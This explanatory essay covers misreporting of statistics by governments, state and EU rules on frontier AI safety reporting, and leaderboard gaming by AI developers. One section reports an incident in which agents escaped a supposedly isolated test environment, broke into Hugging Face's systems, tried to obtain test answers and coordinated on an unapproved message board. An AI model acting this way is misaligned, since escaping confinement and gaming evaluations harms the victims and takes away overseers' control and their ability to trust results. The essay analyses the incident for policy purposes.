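Researchers usually check reported COVID deaths against excess deaths, the number of deaths above that expected in a normal year. Suppose a country normally has 100,000 deaths a year and has 130,000 during the pandemic. If its government attributes only 10,000 of them to the virus, there are three excess deaths for every reported one. This gap doesn't prove manipulation, because the country may have had too few tests or its hospitals may have failed to record some deaths. The study therefore used three different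 indicators of manipulation and allowed for causes of accidental misreporting.

One way to look for invented numbers is to check whether daily counts are unusually smooth, since real counts vary from day to day. Another test uses Benford's law, a pattern in many naturally occurring sets of numbers in which about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly. Neither test would catch a government that knew about it and invented its figures carefully.

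Democracies did better on all three indicators. The study then used machine learning to find which features of democracy mattered most. The best predictors of deliberate undercounting were opposition parties that lacked autonomy and elections that were not free and fair. This fits the idea that someone with an interest in exposing the government has to be free to do so. Some doubt remains because excess deaths are themselves estimates in many countries, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate deliberate undercounting from an inability to count the dead.

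Terrorism data seem to follow a similar pattern. Drakos and Gofas (2006), cited by Briviba and colleagues, found signs that more authoritarian countries with less press freedom under-report attacks. The data often come from the press, so some attacks may be missing because nobody was free to write about them, regardless of what the government reported.

Aid can give governments a reason to understate national income, a figure they normally like to inflate. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that serves the poorest countries, gives grants and cheap loans to countries whose national income per person is below a set limit. A government just above the limit would receive more by appearing poorer. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) found evidence that countries which depend heavily on aid manage their national income figures around the IDA limit. According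 to Briviba and colleagues, the signs of this are weaker in later, revised statistics. One possible reason is that the first figure decides who gets the aid, so a later correction has little effect on what the government receives.

Martinez found the other half of this pattern among low-income countries that were originally eligible for IDA aid. In these countries, the exaggeration he associates with autocracy appears only after they have crossed the income limit for eligibility. Before that, their governments wanted to impress people at home, which favored reporting higher income, but also wanted to keep the aid, which favored reporting lower income. His result shows that they stopped holding back once a higher figure no longer put their aid at risk, not that they had understated their income before. Autocracies' exaggeration of growth also persists through later revisions of the figures,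 perhaps because their home audience continues to matter.

### Officials who report to their superiors

Much of what a national government knows about its country comes from lower officials, who report mainly to the superiors who decide their careers. Even in a democracy, elections affect most of these officials only indirectly, and in an autocracy their superiors may be their only audience.

Superiors reward different things. A study of Chinese counties that also used night-time lights, cited by Briviba and colleagues, found that officials with a prospect of promotion were more likely to inflate local GDP, though the effect was smaller where they were more accountable. In parts of Africa, local officials have misreported data to get more money for their areas. In Russia, Kalgin (2016) found that some bureaucrats inflated their results to look successful, while others avoided attention by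 reporting figures that changed as little as possible from year to year. The cautious officials' reports could be too low in a good year and too high in a bad one, so their average bias might be close to zero despite the manipulation.

China's "death ceilings" are an unusually clear case of a target that rewards low figures. From 2004 the central government set each province a maximum number of accidental deaths in categories such as traffic and industrial accidents, and exceeding it could block officials' promotions. Fisman and Wang (2017) found that reported deaths fell just under the ceiling far more often than just over it. The growth targets produced the opposite pattern, with local governments clustering at or just above the target.

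A province's deaths in one year also influenced its ceiling for the next, so officials had some reason to report extra deaths and earn an easier target. Fisman and Wang found no sign that they did. This ratchet effect evidently mattered less to officials than looking good now. An official who expects to move on within a few years has little to gain from leaving his successor an easy target.

Bunching under the ceiling does not show how much of the improvement was real. Provinces that extended the same career incentives to city officials reported larger falls in accidental deaths. Some of those officials may well have made roads and mines safer, but others could have attributed accidental deaths to illness or recorded them in the following year.

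Air pollution allows a clearer test because reporting can be automated. Chinese cities used to rely on local staff to pass on their pollution readings. The central government then installed monitors that sent the data automatically, starting on different days in different cities. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) found that reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. (The match with Martinez's 35% is a coincidence.) Automation would not itself have made the air dirtier. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low.

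New, more sensitive instruments could also produce a jump in readings, but that would not easily explain why the under-reporting was worse in poorer cities, which presumably had more to lose from a crackdown on polluting industry. The false readings also did harm. After automation, people searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests that many had been breathing bad air without protection because the official figures understated the pollution.

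China automated its monitors without becoming more democratic. The central government wanted accurate readings so it could control local officials, and it had the power to take reporting away from them. An autocracy can therefore get truer reports on matters where its rulers want the truth. Automation does not prevent false reporting when the rulers themselves prefer a false figure, and it works only while the monitors remain independent of local governments. Some privately run stations apparently did not remain independent.

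### Democracies that hide their deficits

Members of the European Union are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Their governments also have to win elections, which is easier if they spend more or tax less. By hiding part of the deficit, they can satisfy both voters and the EU.

An outsider can sometimes detect this by comparing a government's reported deficit with the growth in its debt. If the deficit is 3 billion euros in a year, the debt should grow by about 3 billion. If the debt grows by 5 billion, the extra 2 billion may have an innocent explanation, such as a loan to a state-owned company or a change in exchange rates. But if the debt repeatedly grows by more than the deficit, this suggests that the government is moving spending out of the deficit and into less visible parts of the accounts.

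Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014) found that European governments used such accounting more before elections, particularly in countries with less transparent budgets. Contested elections were part of these governments' reason to misreport. This is consistent with Martinez, who found more exaggeration before elections in autocracies. In both settings, an approaching vote makes good news more valuable, and the government's response depends on how easily someone could detect misreporting.

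Greece is the best-known case. Briviba and colleagues cite Rauch and others (2011), who concluded that Greece had manipulated its economic data to comply with EU criteria. Greece was a democracy throughout, but its public finances were so complicated that neither the free press nor the vocal opposition exposed the problem in time. Politicians from every major party may also prefer not to examine closely the accounts they will have to manage one day.

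The European rules also show how outside scrutiny can both encourage and discourage misreporting. A body that sets a deficit limit gives its members a reason to understate their deficits, but it can make doing so riskier by also auditing their accounts.

### Which institutions make the difference?

A country that knew which parts of an open system keep governments from manipulating statistics could adopt those parts first. Briviba and colleagues looked for them in data on 195 countries from 2013 to 2019. They predicted each country's GDP from its night-time lights, treated the gap between the prediction and the official figure as a measure of manipulation, and compared that gap with the country's institutions.

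| Feature of the country | What they expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Economic openness | Less manipulation | Less manipulation |
| Decentralised government | More manipulation | More manipulation |
| Free press | Less manipulation | No effect |
| Independent statistical office | Less manipulation | No effect |
| Ties to international organisations | Less manipulation | Less where GDP was under-reported, more where it was over-reported |

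The last row is what the article calls "political openness", which is narrower than contested elections and accessible data. Its split result could mean that international organisations bring both checks and targets to meet, but this is a guess.

Economic openness is a plausible safeguard because a country that trades a lot leaves records abroad. If it reports exports of 10 billion dollars but its trading partners record only 7 billion in imports from it, others can question the difference. Martinez's finding that export and import figures are not exaggerated fits this explanation well. Decentralisation, however, gives more officials a chance to adjust the figures before they reach the capital, as happened in Liaoning.

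Surprisingly, the study found no effect from a free press or an independent statistical office, but it is not strong enough to settle the matter. Its measure of manipulation includes every error in the lights data and every honest error in GDP, which could hide a modest effect. Both institutions also change slowly, so seven years may be too short to see much. Briviba and colleagues warn that their correlations may not be causal. They are also inconsistent about democracy, writing in the abstract that it reduces manipulation but reporting no association with political rights in the introduction. They cite a World Bank report that did find better statistical performance in countries with freer media and independent statistical offices, but performance there covers much more than honesty.

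A law that declares a statistical office independent may also have little effect if the government still appoints its head and sets its budget. The COVID study's emphasis on opposition parties suggests that it matters who looks for discrepancies. A free press can publish a discrepancy only after someone finds it, and a party that hopes to replace the government has a motive to look and often the staff to do so.

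### Direction and size

Whether a government is elected is a poor predictor of which way it will skew its reports. The same government may want its growth to look high at home and its income to look low to a donor. Democracies have hidden deficits from the EU, much as Chinese provinces have hidden deaths from Beijing.

Political openness is a better guide to how much governments misreport than to whether they do. Evidence on economic growth and COVID deaths suggests that misreporting is worst where nobody in the country can safely challenge the government, although the exact amounts are uncertain and moderately free countries differ little. Even so, the reliability of a particular figure depends on whether someone can check it. Trade statistics can be fairly reliable in a dictatorship because other countries keep a second record. A democracy's budget can mislead its own parliament for years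 if nobody outside the finance ministry understands the accounts.

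## What must frontier AI developers report, and what may they leave out?

A frontier developer understands its models better than any government does. Until recently, no law required American developers to publish a safety framework or a system card, so they could decide how much to disclose. In 2025 the California legislature found that some developers' voluntary reports were too patchy to protect the public, and it passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). New York amended its own law, the RAISE Act, to resemble California's. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies under different rules.

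### Who must report what

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Every company that trains one has some duties. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies are this large.

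The EU Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The details are in a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
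| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same, except universities | Same as California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
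| What only officials see | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework, model reports, incident reports |
| Which officials | Office of Emergency Services | An office of the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
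| What developers may redact | Trade secrets; details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the unredacted version | Sensitive commercial and security details, in the public summaries |
| False statements | Illegal if material and about catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same | Same | Fines for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission |
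| Who checks | No required audit; attorney general can sue | Same | Independent auditor every year; attorney general can sue | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

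The safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). Large developers are legally required to follow their own frameworks.

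Developers must publish the transparency report with each new or substantially changed model, and a system card can serve as one. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. These laws therefore don't require a developer to report that its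 model gives bad medical advice or discriminates against job applicants, however many people it harms.

### How much would a false report cost?

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for a first violation of any of the state laws. The EU could fine it up to $600 million. In the United States, the fine therefore adds very little to f, the severity of the penalty in the model of misreporting. A developer may fear the publicity of a lawsuit much more. The state caps apply to each violation, and the laws do not explain how to count violations, so a court could conceivably find many in one misleading document.

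In June 2025, New York's legislature passed an earlier version of its frontier AI law with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. The current limits are $1 million and $3 million, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

In all three states these fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty provisions set no fine for failing to do so. Brookings reports that critics worry companies will stay just below the thresholds, which would be bunching. The laws block two easy ways to do this by counting affiliates' revenue and the computing power used for later fine-tuning. A company could still understate its computing power, which is harder for an outsider to check than revenue.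 California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Under the rule on false statements, a developer escapes liability only if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere company can still be liable if it ignored facts it could easily have checked. But the attorney general would first have to discover that the statement was false, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The rule also covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's own framework. An exaggerated claim about how well a model writes software would fall outside it, although the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims under consumer law.

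New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or to correct false information. Ownership is much easier to verify than the risk of a biological attack, so these statements may well be the most accurate reports that developers file.

### The July 2026 event at Hugging Face

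In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

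Arnold and Llerena write that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the event and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report this as an AI safety incident. Of the three laws on such incidents, only California's was in force at the time, but all three use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident.

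| Category | What the law requires | The July event |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised | Limited financial damage |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no injury |
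| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit this | Disputed |

(Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output, so anyone who copies them has the model.)

The second category is slightly more open to argument than the table suggests. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the possible damage exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion. The natural reading is that such a risk has materialised only when damage on that scale occurs, and Arnold and Llerena read it this way. But the category refers only to "harm" and sets no minimum, so one could argue that this incident qualifies, because a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the events that can make a risk catastrophic, and this one did some harm.

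That leaves deception, which has several elements, and the event must satisfy all of them.

One condition for reporting is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass OpenAI's restrictions, and they tried to complete its test with information they were not supposed to have. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may have just used every available means of solving the task, and the public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. This strengthens the case that the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is weaker evidence of deception, because they could have broken the rules without hiding it.

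The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. The July event happened during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking on a specific task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI did not plan for an attack on a real company. They consider this requirement arguably met.

They think the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with limited damage causes far less harm than a mass-casualty event.

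One could reasonably argue instead that the July event falls within the fourth category. That category requires evidence of increased risk, whereas the other three require actual harm, so an event must be able to qualify without causing much damage. Two of the definition's three routes to catastrophe are an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading control, and the July event involved both. If a model attacks a real company when its developer meant to confine it, that is surely some evidence that it could cause greater damage elsewhere. But the fourth category also requires deception, which would still have to be shown. A developer could also reply that the event revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it.

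California seems to have taken the narrower view. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the event.

None of this shows strategic misreporting by OpenAI, which publicly described the event although it arguably had no duty to report it. But the next developer in this position could lawfully say nothing. It would decide for itself whether its model had been deceptive and whether the risk had materially increased, and outsiders would rarely have the facts to dispute its answer. Arnold and Llerena object that an incident report is meant to establish whether these conditions were met, so the law should not require a developer to establish this before it has to report.

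### Wider definitions that lawmakers have used

New York's original law, available in the legal database Counsel Stack, had a broader definition. A "safety incident" included a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested, and the critical failure of any technical control. Both describe the July event well. The incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so people could still have disputed whether the event qualified, but nobody would have had to prove deception. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the amended fourth category likewise requires both deception and increased catastrophic risk.

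The EU's code of practice has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, with a five-day reporting deadline that applies even if no one is injured. The July event fits this category much better. It is less certain whether the duty applied, because the Act covers models on the EU market and one of the two models was unreleased.

Even a mandatory report can be very short. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to its report later but does not have to. OpenAI's voluntary July account probably contained at least what the states ask for, yet Arnold and Llerena list many questions it left open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

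The deadlines also differ in when they start. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026), and Illinois has a similar rule. The New York and Illinois rules make it harder for a company to gain time by delaying its investigation.

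### What a truthful report can omit

Suppose a developer trains a model that is much better at hacking than any model on sale, and uses it only for its own research. The developer does not have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when it makes the model available to a third party. Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count as making it available. The public would learn about the model only if the developer chose to disclose it.

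Officials would learn slightly more. A large developer must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California it can choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change. These summaries are exempt from public records laws. Arnold and Llerena consider this one of the biggest gaps in the laws, since models developers use internally will usually be more capable than those on sale and may have fewer safeguards, as was the case in July.

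Developers may also leave out incidents that injure no one. If a criminal gang copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt, however dangerous the model was. The same is true if the developer loses control of a model and regains it an hour later. Reports of these near misses could warn a regulator of a coming disaster. The authorities will probably have learned of an incident from the news by the time it meets the definition.

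Other laws fill only part of this gap. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reported in September 2026 that companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every US state also requires companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. But a company may have no duty to report an alarming laboratory result if no data was stolen and investors are unaffected.

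The laws also do not specify which tests developers must run. Developers must describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and summarise the assessments they carried out under their frameworks. If a framework includes no test for a particular danger, the report can leave that danger out and still be truthful. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to make the assessment less rigorous or skip it. Polinsky and Shavell analysed the same problem in product safety, where a duty to disclose a product's risks can discourage a firm from finding out about them.

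The problem is less severe here than under a rule that only requires disclosure, because a developer that promises a test in its framework and then skips it can be fined. But the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could drop an inconvenient test shortly before releasing a model, and readers might not learn about the change until after the release. They would still learn about it eventually, which was not certain when frameworks were voluntary.

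### Trade secrets

The states let developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argues that letting developers withhold trade secrets protects too much. Almost any information, including the fact that a model has a particular capability, can be a trade secret if the company keeps it confidential and its secrecy has commercial value. For example, if rivals could copy a developer's efficient new safety test once they knew the basic idea, the developer might lawfully remove the whole test from its report. Readers could not then tell whether the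 test was any good.

A developer may also claim secrecy for information that would not qualify if anyone challenged it. Courts usually decide what is a trade secret only when somebody sues, and neither the bills Hattingh examined nor the redaction provisions enacted in California, New York and Illinois give the government a procedure for contesting a redaction. Hattingh noted that several of the draft bills let officials ask for the unredacted framework, but the redaction sections of the final New York and Illinois laws contain no such right. Illinois does give its auditors the unredacted documents. They could spot an absurd redaction, but Hattingh doubts that private auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle an ambiguous one.

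The exemption could also make stricter rules harder to pass later. American law treats trade secrets as property, so a state that forces a company to publish them may have to pay compensation. Whether it must pay depends largely on what the company could reasonably expect when it invested. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the promise had ended. In 2002 an appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even without an explicit promise, because states had traditionally let the companies keep them secret. Hattingh fears that AI developers will one day argue, similarly, that today's transparency laws gave them reason to expect secrecy.

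Some redactions are clearly justified, such as those that remove a model's instructions for making a pathogen or a list of weaknesses in the developer's own security. But readers and officials who see only the published version cannot tell whether a redaction is justified or just convenient for the developer.

### Employees who know more

Employees can see what the company has left out, so protecting whistleblowers is one of the few ways to expose omissions. California bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by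 clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in a given report. California's law has the same requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the channel as an advance on that law. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

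The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations. But many omissions are lawful, so there may be no violation to report. These provisions also don't protect an employee who goes to the press.

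### Why legislators chose light duties

California first tried a stronger approach with SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency and independent verification. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch".

Nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI model, so a law that prescribed today's tests could oblige developers to keep running them after they had become useless. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. It recommends letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and using that evidence to write better laws.

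Light duties also place little burden on developers. Brookings observes that SB 53 largely writes into law what the major companies already claimed to do, and Anthropic publicly endorsed it for much the same reason. Heavy reporting could take safety staff away from an ongoing emergency and lead developers to rush their assessments before a release. Arnold and Llerena, who want broader reporting, accept that less urgent incidents could have longer deadlines.

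Secrecy also has a security rationale, since the California legislature found that incident reports could threaten public safety if they became public. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because a report that only an official reads cannot embarrass them publicly. But it removes the check that comes from several audiences reading the same report. Investors, rivals and customers will see only anonymous totals, which California must produce annually from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois from January 2029. Because so few developers are covered, even these totals may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous.

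The arguments about cost and changing science justify letting developers choose their methods, but they do not explain why nobody has to check the results. Ziosi and her co-authors call California's approach "trust but verify", but SB 53 requires no audit and gives officials no express power to inspect a model or demand a developer's test records. The attorney general can obtain evidence by suing, but that requires some prior suspicion. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen independent assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

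Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Its bill still drew little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

New York could close some gaps without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to report information after a critical safety incident. A bill introduced in May 2026, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028.

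As of mid-September 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically for frontier developers, CNA reported, although members of Congress had introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. California and New York could let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state rules. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its entire Act, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

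## Do AI developers overstate what their models can do?

A developer that reports high scores for its AI model can gain customers, recruits and money. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that topping the rankings helps AI companies win customers and sometimes hire engineers and researchers. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the scores on one leaderboard affected how people judged billions of dollars of investment. Developers have little incentive to report low scores, because the American state laws base their duties on computing power and revenue rather than test scores. We should therefore expect developers to overstate capability.

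Most capability scores come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. As with the antidepressant trials, a developer can mislead people even if every number it publishes is accurate. It can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, train the model on questions that appear in the test, or run the test under unusually favourable conditions.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

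Users of Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses these votes to score each model. A model that scores 50 points above another should win about 57% of the votes between them.

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and chance variation in the votes gives each copy's measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1215 on average. If the developer publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's score by about 15 points without altering any votes. With 27 copies, the overstatement will be about 20 points.

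*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many model versions privately and choose which to publish. The study used data on two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. It counted 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

To test how much a developer could gain by submitting several entries and discarding the lower scores, researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena (formerly LMArena), which operates the leaderboard, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer that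 can discard the lower score still benefits from that error.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree widely about how much a developer gains from testing multiple versions. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests 20 versions and estimated a gain of about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten versions. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily, and puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

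Much of this disagreement is about how much the versions differ. The best of 50 scores will be about 11 points too high if the scores have a standard deviation of only about 5. A 50-point gain from picking the best of 20 requires a standard deviation of about 27, which is too large to come from luck in the voting alone, so most of that gain would have to come from real differences between versions. In that case the winner is better at pleasing Arena's voters, and its score is fair if the developer releases that version. Arena makes a similar argument, and adds that helping developers find their best model is good.

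But a model can improve on the leaderboard without improving much elsewhere. Developers receive the questions that users put to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

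Arena also argues that any advantage from luck disappears as new votes come in. That helps less at launch, when the company quotes the score but few people have voted on the released model. Arena planned to label scores provisional until they had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models at once, so a developer could avoid the label by testing ten.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after the leaderboard seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely. They disclose both facts. Arena depends on people trusting its rankings. It says its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. The researchers could not see the final scores of Meta's private models, so the study shows that Meta had an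 opportunity to select the best one, but not how much it gained.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Its announcement, reproduced by Willison, advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released.

The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (The Decoder, 2025). The operator published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. The operator then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News.

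Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. LeCun may not be a neutral witness, because he was leaving to start his own company and criticised Meta's AI operation more widely.

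Still, the Meta case is unusually good evidence of strategic overstatement. Meta had an obvious incentive, it tailored the model to the test, and the released version did worse. LeCun's account makes an innocent misunderstanding of the rules less likely. Meta left out the fact that customers could not expect the same performance from the model they downloaded.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and claimed it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people.

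ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, obtained them by using different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls, among other things, what the model can remember.

ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work. For example, a model might work out that a red square opens a door and plan its next ten moves. With the Standard harness, it has to write this down or work it out again.

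ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness made far more difference than the effort level. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra did better with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness, and it cost less to run ($23,457 rather than $26,098).

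OpenAI had argued for such a set-up five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public practice games. OpenAI's products use the changed settings, so it considers the higher score a better guide to what customers will get.

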